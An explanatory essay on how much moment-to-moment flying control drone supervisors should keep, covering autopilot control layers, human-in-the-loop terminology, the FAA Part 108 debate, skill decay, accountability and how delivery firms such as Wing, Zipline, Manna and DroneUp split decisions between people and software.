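# Supervising or Hand-Flying Drones: Who Should Make Moment-to-Moment Flight Decisions

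## What it means to fly, to supervise and to delegate

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The term includes palm-sized toys and military jets, but most of the aircraft in this debate are small civil multirotors, which are lifted by several propellers, or hybrids, which take off vertically and cruise on a wing. They deliver parcels, photograph roofs and power lines, and search for missing people. A person on the ground is responsible for each flight. Until fairly recently, that person usually hand-flew the aircraft, steering it continuously with two sticks while watching it or its camera picture. Many drones now follow a route, avoid obstacles and land without manual control, often beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the responsible person cannot see the aircraft directly. The pilot has become a supervisor, who watches one or more automated flights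 and intervenes when something looks wrong.

People who build, fly and regulate drones disagree about how much flying such a supervisor should still be able to do. Some insist on a pilot who can take the controls, some think a supervisor without manual controls is safer, and others would answer the question separately for each kind of decision. "The controls" is ambiguous, because a modern drone has several layers of control and no human operates the lowest.

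### The decisions in one delivery

Suppose a multirotor carries medicine four kilometres across a suburb at 15 metres a second, a trip of about four and a half minutes. The slowest decision is whether to launch. It depends on wind, battery charge, other traffic and the state of the landing site, and it can take minutes, or hours if a storm is passing. The only harm in waiting is that the medicine arrives late.

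A person or software may have to change the drone's route during a flight, for example because police have closed the airspace over a street or a headwind is draining the battery faster than planned. Choosing between another route and a return home takes seconds to minutes, and a multirotor can hover while a person decides, for as long as the battery lasts.

Near the house there is less time to decide. When a cable crosses the garden, a child runs towards the landing spot or a gust pushes the drone sideways as it descends, the decision has to be made within a few seconds at most, and sometimes within a fraction of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react even to a signal they expect, and at cruising speed the drone covers almost four metres in that time.

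At the lowest level, the aircraft has to stay upright. A multirotor does not do this naturally, so its motors need constant small corrections. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, most motion-sensor drivers take a thousand samples a second and pass on a combined reading 250 times a second. About sixty of these readings go by in the time a person takes to react and begin moving a thumb. The term "micro-decision" covers everything from these corrections to dodging a cable or adjusting a landing.

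Software makes the fastest corrections through a chain of controllers, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* sets out. An estimator first combines the sensor readings to estimate the aircraft's position, velocity and tilt. A position controller compares the estimated position with the target and commands a velocity in proportion to the gap. With a gain of one per second, it commands a drone two metres off target to move back at two metres a second. A velocity controller compares that command with the actual velocity and commands an acceleration. An ordinary multirotor moves sideways only by tilting, so the software converts the acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust. An attitude controller turns the error in tilt into a rate of rotation, a rate controller turns the error in that rate into a twisting force, and a mixer divides the thrust and twisting force among the motors.

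The position and attitude controllers rest on simple proportion. The velocity and rate controllers use a slightly richer formula, known by the initials PID:

*correction = P × (error now) + I × (error added up over time) + D × (how fast the error is changing)*

P, I and D are numbers that an engineer tunes. In a steady crosswind, the I term keeps the drone leaning into the wind after the error has reached zero.

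### What the sticks command

A pilot's stick inputs enter this chain partway down, and the flight mode determines where. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* lists several manual modes. In Position mode, the easiest, the sticks work rather like a car's accelerator pedal. When the pilot releases them, the aircraft levels itself, brakes to a stop and holds its position even in wind. In Altitude mode it levels itself and keeps its height but drifts. In Stabilized mode it only levels itself. Acro mode, used for rolls and loops, gives the pilot the most direct control of these modes. When the pilot releases the sticks, the aircraft stops rotating but stays at its current angle. Even in Acro, the rate controller and the mixer run the motors. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, the guide to another major autopilot, describes close equivalents, including Stabilize, which levels the aircraft, and Loiter, which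 also holds height and position.

A pilot who hand-flies a modern multirotor is therefore sending commands to a stabiliser. Engineers who study remote control distinguish sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the whole task to the other. A multirotor pilot always shares control. A takeover, in which control passes from software to a person during a flight, trades only the upper layers of control, while the software keeps the lower ones.

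A person can also leave the sticks alone and give a high-level command, which the aircraft works out how to carry out. In PX4's Return mode, for example, the aircraft climbs to a safe altitude, flies a clear path to its home or another safe point, and lands. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) put all these levels of control into one interface for simulated building inspections. The operator could let a drone inspect by itself, move the waypoints on its route, or fly it with two sticks using its camera view. The operator could hand-fly only one drone at a time. Meanwhile, the others continued on their own, resolving conflicts between their routes and holding position or returning home if something went wrong.

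The dispute is about who should pick the path round the cable, the landing spot and the route. These decisions sit above motor control, which nobody in the dispute proposes to return to a human.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the argument uses three phrases. A human is in the loop when the system cannot carry out a given action until a person commands or approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts by itself and no person can intervene in time.

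One flight can fit all three descriptions, because each applies to a given action. In the medicine delivery, a supervisor might have to click to approve the launch (in the loop), then watch the software reroute around a storm, with a cancel button within reach (on the loop). Nobody can interrupt the motor corrections (out of the loop), even when an expert is flying by hand. Calling a whole drone "human in the loop" therefore conveys very little unless the reader knows which decision the speaker means.

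These definitions come, in roughly this form, from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three groups: those that need a human command to select targets and deliver force, those that act under an operator who can override them, and those that act with no human input. US military policy draws similar lines in different words. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

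The loop in "human in the loop" was at first a control loop of the kind inside an autopilot. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the earliest printed use of the phrase they could find to a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, and they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. The setting was missile fire control, and engineers treated the human as a part of the machine. It was a rather troublesome part, because people change their behaviour to suit the task and the designer's equations then no longer describe them. Two of those engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, wrote in 1954 that the human's share of the work should if possible be no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. By 1963 "out of the loop" was a catchphrase in the Apollo programme. "On the loop" came later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009 predicted that humans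 would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", two years before the first use in that sense listed by Anderson and Fort.

This history left "in the loop" with two meanings, and a drone operator can fit one without the other. A pilot flying by hand is in the loop as the 1950s engineers meant it, as one element in a continuous circuit of sensing and correction. A supervisor who clicks "approve" is in the loop as the weapons debate means it, but may have no part in that circuit. Practitioners tend to combine the two meanings. Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, a feature for an Australian flight-safety magazine, quotes the chief remote pilot of the University of Adelaide, Mitchell Bannink, who describes civil drones as mostly "in the loop" because people both fly them and make the decisions at every stage. Some researchers on automated cars also require attention.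 Under a 2018 definition that Anderson and Fort cite, a driver who is steering but not monitoring the road counts as out of the loop.

A person can also end up off the loop because there is too little time to intervene, even if the design stays the same. Human Rights Watch gives the example of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator has about half a second to veto its action. The organisation classes C-RAM as automatic, a step short of fully autonomous, but its definition of fully autonomous weapons includes those with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a difference. Similarly, a drone supervisor who has a cancel button but no time to press it is only nominally on the loop.

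### Ten levels and four functions

Supervising machines was a recognised job long before drones had supervisors. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of posts that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A few years earlier Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, and their report contains the scale that most later writers start from. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

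1. The person makes the decision and leaves the computer only its execution.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects one action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
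7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only when the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program rates the matter worth reporting.
10. The computer settles whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Up to level 5 the human is in the loop, and level 6 fairly describes being on the loop. From level 7 the person is told about an action afterwards, if at all. In flight, a report can still help, because a turn takes several seconds and a report at its start may leave time to cancel the rest.

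A single scale of automation suggests that any control the machine gains is control the person loses, and that a whole system operates at one level. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

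Avoiding a helicopter shows why the split is useful. Suppose one appears ahead of the delivery drone, low and coming towards it. The equipment that finds other aircraft and keeps clear of them goes by the name of detect and avoid, and sometimes includes a person. Each function could fall to either side:

| Function | If software does it | If a person does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A receiver picks up the helicopter's position broadcast; cameras or microphones search for aircraft that do not broadcast | An observer on a rooftop looks and listens, and radios in |
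| Analysing it | A program projects both paths forward and computes how close they will pass | A supervisor judges from a map whether two symbols will meet |
| Choosing | A rule selects a descent to 20 metres | The supervisor picks "descend", "hold" or "land" |
| Acting | The autopilot converts the choice into tilt and thrust | A pilot pushes the stick down |

Almost any mixture is possible. One operator might automate everything except the choice and set that at level 5, so the drone descends only after a click. Another might use a human observer for the first function and automate the other three.

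The better the system performs the first function, the more time is left for the rest. If the helicopter and the drone fly towards each other at 50 and 15 metres a second, the gap closes at 65 metres a second. A sensor that detects the helicopter at two kilometres leaves about 31 seconds, enough for a supervisor to look at the map and choose, so requiring a click can be a real safeguard. If the sensor detects it at 500 metres, less than eight seconds remain for analysis, choice and manoeuvre together, and waiting for a click may take too long and become a hazard.

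Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A supervisor who decides based on a computed miss distance is judging whether to believe that number instead of judging the helicopter directly, and usually has no independent way to check it.

### Being told, being able to intervene, being able to steer

People arguing about "human control" often conflate three different powers. When a drone avoids a helicopter, the supervisor may be told about the manoeuvre, may be able to stop or change it, or may be able to fly the drone themselves. A supervisor can have any one of these powers without the others.

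An operator can know what a drone is doing without being able to change it. In Marchbank's article, Cameron Devries of the drone maker Textron Systems Australia describes automated emergency procedures. If an engine fails, the system starts to cut the electrical load and head for base, and the operator sees an error signal and knows that the first steps are under way. To change those steps, the operator needs a separate command, which a designer may or may not provide.

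A supervisor whose only controls are hold, return and land can end a bad manoeuvre but cannot steer the aircraft through a better one, so the aircraft will do only what somebody designed in advance. Several delivery companies run their control rooms this way.

Steering without information is common, though it is perhaps the least obvious combination. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft has hit turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. Such a pilot may have excellent controls and still fail to notice a helicopter that is outside the camera's view and not marked on the screen. Losing the radio or data connection, known as a lost link, removes all three powers at once. The drone then flies with the human out of the loop, even if the operator's paperwork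 describes the flight as hand-flown.

### Fixed automation and learned components

Most automatic flying uses older and simpler methods than AI, although newspapers tend to call any drone that flies itself an "AI drone". The PX4 controllers are formulas with tuned numbers, so an engineer can work out what they will do with a given error. Return mode is a fixed sequence. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network until it marks washing lines correctly in training pictures, without anyone writing a rule for what a washing line looks like. Such a component can do things for which no workable formula exists, but nobody can work out in advance from its numbers what it will do with a picture unlike those it was trained on.

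The word "autonomous" does not mark this boundary, because sources define it differently. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, calls a robot automatic if it runs through a set sequence in a structured setting, and autonomous if it adjusts its motors to sensor readings in an open one. By that definition, a PX4 drone hovering in the wind is autonomous. Under the Air Force plan, the same drone would be only automated, even if it changed course by itself to avoid traffic and weather, because the plan reserved "full autonomy" for something beyond preprogrammed decision logic.

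Current drones generally use fixed methods to stabilise themselves, hold position and follow a route. Learned controllers for these jobs exist, mainly in racing research, but they are not the norm. Learned networks are most common in recognising people, cables and safe landing spots in camera images, and in detecting aircraft that broadcast no position. The hardware is often divided the same way. PX4 describes two typical designs, one with only a flight controller and the other with a separate companion computer as well. The companion computer usually does the heavy image processing. Manufacturers seldom publish enough detail to show which methods a particular model uses for each task.

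How much authority a component holds does not depend on whether it is learned. Devries describes machine learning that monitors the aircraft in flight and warns that a part may soon fail. The operator then decides whether and how to respond, so this component sits near the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. The rate controller involves no learning, yet it acts hundreds of times a second without human approval.

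Learned components fail in their own way. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour, because it had learned to rely on unimportant cues. It may also report high confidence when it is wrong. Their remedy, which their company builds into its own product, is to let the learned component propose and a separate, simpler component decide. They find the same arrangement in recent papers from European and American aviation regulators, which place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, hold it to hard limits and keep a human on the loop. Those papers are concept documents and roadmaps. Together with an industry standard still in draft, they do not yet amount to a certification system.

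On the delivery drone, such a monitor could prevent it from descending faster than two metres a second, or from landing where the rangefinder measures a slope. It would still allow the drone to land on a picnic blanket if the lawn was flat and clear of obstacles. Only the learned component, or a person looking at the picture, could recognise the blanket.

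## The case for a pilot who can take the controls

A supervisor who sees that a drone is about to land on people at a picnic needs a way to stop it, and many drone operators think the supervisor should have manual controls. They are happy for software to do most of the flying, but they expect that it will eventually handle a situation badly, and they want a trained pilot who can then take over and steer.

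They made this case at length in 2025, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine BVLOS flights. Under the proposal, flight coordinators would give high-level commands and have no manual controls. The final rule entered regulatory review on 10 July 2026, and the FAA had until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

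### What operators, emergency services and unions asked for

The FAA received more than 3,000 comments on the proposal. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarizes them. Industry groups and operators complained that the proposal eliminates, in the law firm's words, "the safety backstop of human intervention". Individual operators made the same point. Vic Moss, who heads the Drone Service Providers Alliance, told Commercial UAV News, "I want to be able to take over the drone." He gave the example of following construction equipment 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) away, which some operators may do by hand under an FAA waiver but could not do under the proposal.

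Two companies that earn their living from training pilots, and so have a stake in the answer, also made this case. Drone U's *Part 108* (2025) offers model comments for readers to adapt, including a warning that removing human override "creates brittle failure points", where a system that has worked well fails completely. DroneXL (2025) reported that Pilot Institute, in a 28-page filing, objected that the simplified controls would rule out manual flying when satellite positioning fails, and asked the FAA to keep a legal route for BVLOS flights that are not autonomous. DroneXL (2025) also listed Pilot Institute in a coalition of six groups that drew up a counterproposal with room for pilots.

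Emergency services want manual control for a more practical reason. DRONERESPONDERS (2025), a public-safety drone group, told its members that their flights are not fully autonomous and probably will not be soon, "because of the need to follow activity". The University of Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab has experience with automation, having flown swarms of small drones under a waiver. Yet it also writes in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that in many emergency flights, a pilot works alongside autonomous systems and makes critical adjustments in real time.

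Airline pilots' unions want a human in command. Newbery's letter to Hong Kong's legislature, *Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), attached the drone policy of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). The federation wanted a responsible person in command of every drone, a pilot able to control the flight path "as necessary for the safe conduct of the flight", and no more than one aircraft per pilot. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether a reroute command would count as controlling the flight path. ECA and IFALPA later wrote in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that people should keep full control and accountability in all operations. According to African Pilot (2026), that includes the ability to override an AI system at any time.

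Other pilots' groups opposed Part 108 on different grounds, so their opposition doesn't count as support for the backstop argument. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents 300,000 people, objected mainly to rules that would make some crewed aircraft give way to drones. It wanted every BVLOS drone to be able to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft (AOPA, 2025). Balloonists had similar worries. The transport unions' comment, *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, 2025), asked for pilot-grade certificates, more training and tighter airspace limits, but not for manual override. ALPA, the largest US airline pilots' union, even asks for more automation in one respect. Its *Safe Integration of New Airspace Users* calls for automatic fail-safes, such as a programmed return home, when a drone loses its link.

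### Situations that nobody designed for

Designers can prepare a drone only for conditions that somebody has thought of. IFALPA's 2017 policy says people can make decisions in ambiguous situations, take over when systems fail and learn on the spot. IFALPA applies the same reasoning to airliners in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), which says that because automation may be inadequate in unforeseen circumstances, pilots must be able to switch it off and fly by hand.

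A pilot can handle many surprises without flying the drone manually. If it is about to land on people having a picnic, for example, a "hold" command is enough. Manual control matters when every high-level command would make things worse, or when the aircraft can no longer carry out those commands.

Pilot Institute's example, the loss of satellite positioning, can be a case of the second kind. Hold, return and reroute all require an estimate of the drone's position. Without one, a drone that has no other way to sense its movement can only stay level, keep its height and drift. Suppose it is 60 metres up in a wind of 6 metres a second and the supervisor orders it to land. Descending at 2 metres a second, it would take 30 seconds to reach the ground, and the wind could carry it nearly 180 metres in that time. A pilot with control sticks and a camera view could tilt the drone into the wind and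 choose where it lands.

That is a good argument for some backup, but the backup need not be a pilot. With a downward-facing camera to measure drift, the software could also tilt the drone into the wind. Once a commenter has described a failure, designers can plan for it. The argument is strongest for failures nobody has anticipated, but it is hard to say whether a remote pilot would have a working link and the right view on screen when one occurred.

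### Faults that sensors and software share

Engineers guard against a bad sensor by adding a second one. Suppose each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 flights. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors fail together once in a million flights. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a mirrored wall, they fail together about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often. A third sensor of the same kind hardly helps, but a pilot might, because a person can recognise a mirrored building.

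In The Droning Company's *The Human Side of Autonomy* (2025), the inspection firm Sky Ladder Drones gives examples of sensor problems. Near glass, a drone may mistake a reflection for a wall or fail to detect a real obstacle. Near substations and steel structures, magnetic interference can disrupt the compass and the position estimate. The firm's experienced pilots then switch to ATTI mode, which, like PX4's Altitude mode, does not hold position, and steady the aircraft by eye. Sky Ladder sells piloted inspections, but the physical problems it describes are real.

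Two crashes in Arizona look like a shared fault on a larger scale. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), reportedly hit the same crane boom in Tolleson within minutes of each other. AOPA declined to guess at the cause, but it thought that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem, and it questioned the drones' collision-avoidance technology. Anyone who learned of the first crash in time could have kept the second drone away from the crane, although a hold command would have been enough, without hand-flying.

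A remote pilot is also less independent of the software than this argument implies. The pilot often looks through the same camera the software uses, and sees the drone on a map at the position the faulty estimator reports. When low sun blinds the camera, neither the pilot nor the software can see. The pilot can independently check the software only with a separate source of information, such as an observer on a roof or a second traffic feed. Designers can get some of the same independence by adding a different type of sensor and a simple monitor like the ones Grosvenor and colleagues build.

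### Inspection, rescue and damaged aircraft

In some jobs, nobody can plan the route in advance. A police drone may have to follow a suspect who keeps changing direction, or an inspector may notice a stain under a bridge and want to see it from the other side. Scott Shtofman of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International told Commercial UAV News that the proposal expects drones to mostly follow a planned route, but that commercial operators may know the area they will work in without knowing exactly where they will be at each moment.

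This is the most convincing of the practical arguments, but it supports having a pilot who steers routinely rather than one who serves as a backstop. Aloft, which makes airspace software for drone operators, told the FAA that most BVLOS flights today combine automation with human control. It described pilot intervention as an intentional safety tool rather than a fallback. The police pilot steers as part of the job, and so is already watching the scene, has the feel of the aircraft and is in practice. A person who supervises parcel deliveries along fixed routes and might have to take over twice a year has none of these advantages.

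Some of this work may soon no longer need manual control. A command to follow a chosen vehicle or circle a chosen point can replace much of the hand-flying. Flight in confined spaces is harder to automate. Sky Ladder points out that inside ducts and industrial plant, a drone's downwash kicks up debris, and one wrong automatic correction can cause a collision.

Damage to the aircraft is a fairly weak argument for manual control, at least on multirotors. When a motor fails on a drone with four propellers, the pilot's stick commands still go through the same rate controller and mixer, which may not have been designed for three motors. Unless the software redistributes the thrust almost at once, no stick movement will save the aircraft. The pilot's useful contribution is to choose where it comes down. That choice can matter a great deal on a winged drone. One that loses its engine at 120 metres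 and glides ten metres forward for each metre of height can travel 1.2 kilometres. At 20 metres a second, that gives the pilot about a minute to choose a landing spot.

### Why rescues are hard to count

Well-documented cases of a remote pilot saving a civil drone by hand are surprisingly hard to find, given how often operators describe manual control as a backstop. Sky Ladder says switching to ATTI mode can save thousands of dollars, but doesn't identify a date, place or flight. Aloft cites thousands of waivers as proof that people and automation work together safely. But a waiver is permission to fly, so the number of waivers doesn't show how many aircraft pilots have rescued.

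The famous rescues come from crewed aviation. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York, and the captain landed the airliner on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The crew could see the river and feel the engines lose power. In its 2017 policy, IFALPA cites averted catastrophes in general, but as evidence for having a pilot on board. It concedes that a person who is not on board will struggle to be aware enough of the situation to use the human strengths that avert them, which seriously weakens the case for letting a remote pilot take the controls.

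Better records would help, but even a complete list of takeovers would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the software would have done. Suppose pilots take over 100 times. In 8 cases, the pilot saves a drone that would have crashed. In 87, the pilot safely lands a drone that would have landed safely anyway. In the other 5, the pilot crashes a drone that would have landed safely. On balance the pilots have saved three aircraft, but the company sees only 95 safe landings and 5 crashes.

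If takeovers instead saved 5 aircraft and crashed 8, the net loss would be three aircraft. The company would still see 92 safe landings and 8 crashes, which looks much the same as before. Pilots would remember many of the safe landings as saves and talk about them. Investigators might attribute the crashes to pilot error, which suggests better training as the remedy and leaves the manual controls unquestioned. The software corrects for thousands of gusts a day, but nobody writes reports about those corrections.

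The same habit can be unfair to pilots. If the software flies a drone into trouble and hands control to the pilot a second before impact, the last control input is the pilot's, and that crash may be recorded as pilot error too.

### Skill decay

Hand-flying skill fades without practice, so a backup pilot becomes less reliable as the automation improves. If a supervisor oversees 40 flights a day and one flight in 400 needs a takeover, the supervisor flies by hand about once every ten working days. If the software becomes a hundred times more reliable, the next takeover comes after about 1,000 working days, or more than four years, and the supervisor may not have flown by hand since training.

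The flying will also be harder than anything in that training. The pilot takes over because something has gone wrong, so the aircraft may be drifting, short of battery or already close to an obstacle. Position mode, the easiest to fly, may be unavailable because the position estimate has failed. The pilot then has to fly in a less forgiving mode, using a camera view and a link with some delay.

Airlines know this problem well. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots had full controls and several minutes to recover, but no training in hand-flying at high altitude. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

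Supporters of manual control answer that pilots should practise. ECA and IFALPA want training that preserves core flying skills, and Sky Ladder trains its pilots in both automated and precision manual flight. The FAA proposed five hours of supervised experience for Part 108 personnel. The Transportation Trades Department called this too low, comparing it with the 25-hour minimum that US airlines require. Regular simulator sessions would also help. Practice costs an inspection firm little, since its pilots hand-fly anyway. A delivery company would be paying to maintain a skill its staff almost never use, and it would need to show that spending the money on a second sensor would not save more aircraft.

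IFALPA's policy for airliners is that taking control should require no exceptional skill, alertness or strength, which makes designers partly responsible for whether a pilot can do it. By that standard, a drone that gives its pilot control in an unfamiliar mode while drifting towards a wire does not have a usable manual backup.

### Who answers for the flight

The remaining argument is that one person should be responsible for each flight. Existing US rules give the remote pilot in command that legal responsibility for drones. DroneUp, a delivery company that supports much of Part 108, "unequivocally opposes" abolishing the role, arguing that proven roles and clear accountability support aviation's safety culture. IFALPA adds that the person in command needs an independent safety mandate. A company loses money when it cancels a flight in bad weather, so somebody should be able to cancel it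 without asking the company. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, which discusses crewed aircraft, describes the pilot as a "safety conscience" and notes that US law lets a pilot in command break operating rules when safety requires it.

People who are responsible for an automated system but have little real control over it can be unfairly blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had only limited control over the machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation. According to EPIC, a network of ethnographers, this may happen accidentally or intentionally. Elish is therefore wary of the phrase "human in the loop", which suggests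 that human judgement can always overrule the automation.

An Observer column reposted on the blog Memex applies the idea to the Air France pilots and to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also faulted Uber's safety oversight. The driver had a steering wheel and a brake pedal throughout, but having these controls did not prevent the crash or the criminal charge.

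Elish's idea therefore supports two opposite remedies for drones. One is to give the person held responsible real control of the aircraft. IFALPA's list comes close to specifying what that requires: one aircraft per pilot, all the information needed to take responsibility, freedom from distraction and limits on duty time. A pilot working under those conditions can fairly answer for the flight, but a supervisor watching twenty drones with an override button for each cannot. That supervisor would be blamed both for using the override badly and for not using it.

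The other remedy is to stop holding the individual liable. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes a meeting on Part 108 where industry leaders welcomed the proposal to move responsibility from pilots to certified organisations, partly because it "alleviates undue pilot-level liability". The organisation chooses the software, the staffing and the number of aircraft per person, so there is a good case for holding it liable when those choices prove inadequate. It could still give flight coordinators too little training and blame them afterwards, and critics thought the proposal left room for this. Pilot Institute noted that the proposal set no standard test or certificate for flight coordinators and allowed duty days of up to 14 hours.

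Someone can also share responsibility for a flight without having manual controls. US airline dispatchers, whom Pilot Institute held up as a model, train for 200 hours and hold a federal certificate. They share responsibility with the captain for planning a flight and deciding whether it should leave, but they never fly the aircraft. DroneUp's minimum request is similar. If the FAA will not keep the remote pilot, the company wants a more rigorously trained "Remote Operational Control Specialist" to replace the flight coordinator, but its published position does not ask for manual controls.

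## The case for supervision without manual controls

At Wing and Zipline, two of the largest drone-delivery companies, the people who oversee flights do not steer the aircraft, much like airline dispatchers. Wing gives them no joystick. Zipline lets them divert a drone but leaves the flying to the software. Both companies still call them pilots, the term used in existing US rules.

Some larger aircraft work the same way, including Windracers' cargo drone, which has a ten-metre wingspan. In *Drone Operations in the Age of Autonomy*, Waterford, who heads the firm's mission software, writes that "nobody is flying the aircraft" and that this is deliberate. The operator watches the flight and can delay or abort a parachute drop of medical supplies. Companies that work this way give both safety and commercial reasons, often together.

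### From order to return

Wing is seeking approval to deliver from up to 75 sites around Houston, and the FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) describes each stage of a flight. Wing prepared the document under the FAA's supervision, so the description is largely the company's own.

Each site, or nest, is a patch of car park with up to 24 drones on charging pads. Each day, before a drone may carry anything, it must hover about two metres up for about a minute while it exercises its systems. When a customer orders, planning software picks a drone and plans a route to the address and back that stays clear of Wing's other flights, all before take-off. The software can also route flights around schools and nurseries at certain times of day.

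The drone climbs to seven metres and hovers for half a minute while a worker attaches the package. It then rises to between 45 and 90 metres and cruises at 59 miles an hour. It takes about six minutes to reach an address at the edge of the delivery area, six miles away. At the address, it descends to seven metres, lowers the package on a line, climbs again, flies back and lands on its assigned pad. Wing says the drone itself checks the drop zone for obstacles such as cars and trampolines, and can move to avoid them.

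Onboard software checks the drone's health throughout the flight. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, a drone that cannot finish its mission either returns to the nest or makes a slow, controlled landing, aiming for trees or fields where people are less likely to be. Staff then collect it. This describes how Wing designed the drone to behave and is not a record of where drones have actually come down.

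### What a Wing supervisor sees and can do

The supervisors work in offices in Palo Alto and near Dallas, and one shift may cover flights in both Virginia and Texas. They have no joystick and no live camera feed, Blanks wrote in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. They monitor deliveries, weather, other air traffic and system health, and respond to alerts. Local ground staff do anything that requires touching a drone, such as straightening it on its charging pad. A reporter who watched deliveries in Frisco, Texas, wrote in Flying's *How It's Delivered* that the supervisors were in another suburb about an hour's drive away, "watching dots on a screen".

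*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator study, run with Wing, that reproduced much of this workstation. The left monitor showed Wing's map of its active drones, with a weather report in the corner. The right monitor showed crewed aircraft, plotted from the positions they broadcast by radio (ADS-B), beside a chat window. Supervisors did everything with a mouse, clicking on aircraft for details and moving or zooming the maps. When the weather turned bad, the researchers expected them to pause the system, which stops further drones from launching. Some took a while to notice the change, but the study showed the weather as plain text on a slide because the researchers could not manipulate the live tools.

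Supervisors can also stop individual flights. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird drone require that the pilot can safely discontinue a flight and that the system can abort a takeoff. These commands let a supervisor end a flight early but not steer the drone.

### What other operators leave to the person

Zipline's supervisors have more say over where an aircraft goes. Before its home-delivery service began, Zipline wrote in *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* that they would be able to override a flight path because of bad weather or an unexpected aircraft. Zipline's job advert *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot in Command)* (2026) gives the person hired the "final safety call" for several aircraft at once. The work includes deciding whether to launch, divert or recover a drone, and dealing with automation faults and lost communications.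 The advert lists troubleshooting skills and quick judgement but does not mention manual flying skills. Initial training takes about two weeks.

Zipline's delivery drones make the final approach automatically. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* describes how the drone hovers about 80 metres up and lowers a pod with its own propellers and cameras. The pod steers itself to the landing spot, and a Zipline engineer told the magazine that it can distinguish flat concrete from a flat swimming pool. The company manages all its US flights from two remote centres.

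Manna, an Irish company, also has drones that fly themselves, but a person must approve each drop. According to STV News' *Drone takeaways take off in Ireland and could land in the UK*, the drone descends from 65 metres to 14 over the customer's garden and a camera switches on. A pilot then has to press a button to confirm that nobody is below. A safety supervisor also authorises each flight before take-off, as Irish Tech News' *Coffee from the sky* reports, although the drone responds to faults in the air without waiting for anyone. Wing leaves the check of the garden to software, so even companies that do without manual controls disagree about whether a person should make that check.

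DroneUp gives the pilot much more to do. A draft of its pilot manual, Lamprecht's *Mission Console*, describes a pilot who starts the mission, checks a video picture of the delivery spot, and starts the winch. The pilot's main commands are:

| Command | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| Pause | Holds its position and stops the winch |
| Defensive Crouch | Stops, then descends to 80 feet (24 metres) to keep clear of a crewed aircraft |
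| Return to Home | Works out a new route to its landing point, around no-fly areas |
| Alternate Landing Zone | Flies to the nearest back-up site and hovers until the pilot decides what to do |
| Land in Place | Lands where it is |
| Fly To | Moves to a spot the pilot clicks on the map, inside a virtual fence |
| Click to Fly | Flies to points the pilot clicks, even across the fence |

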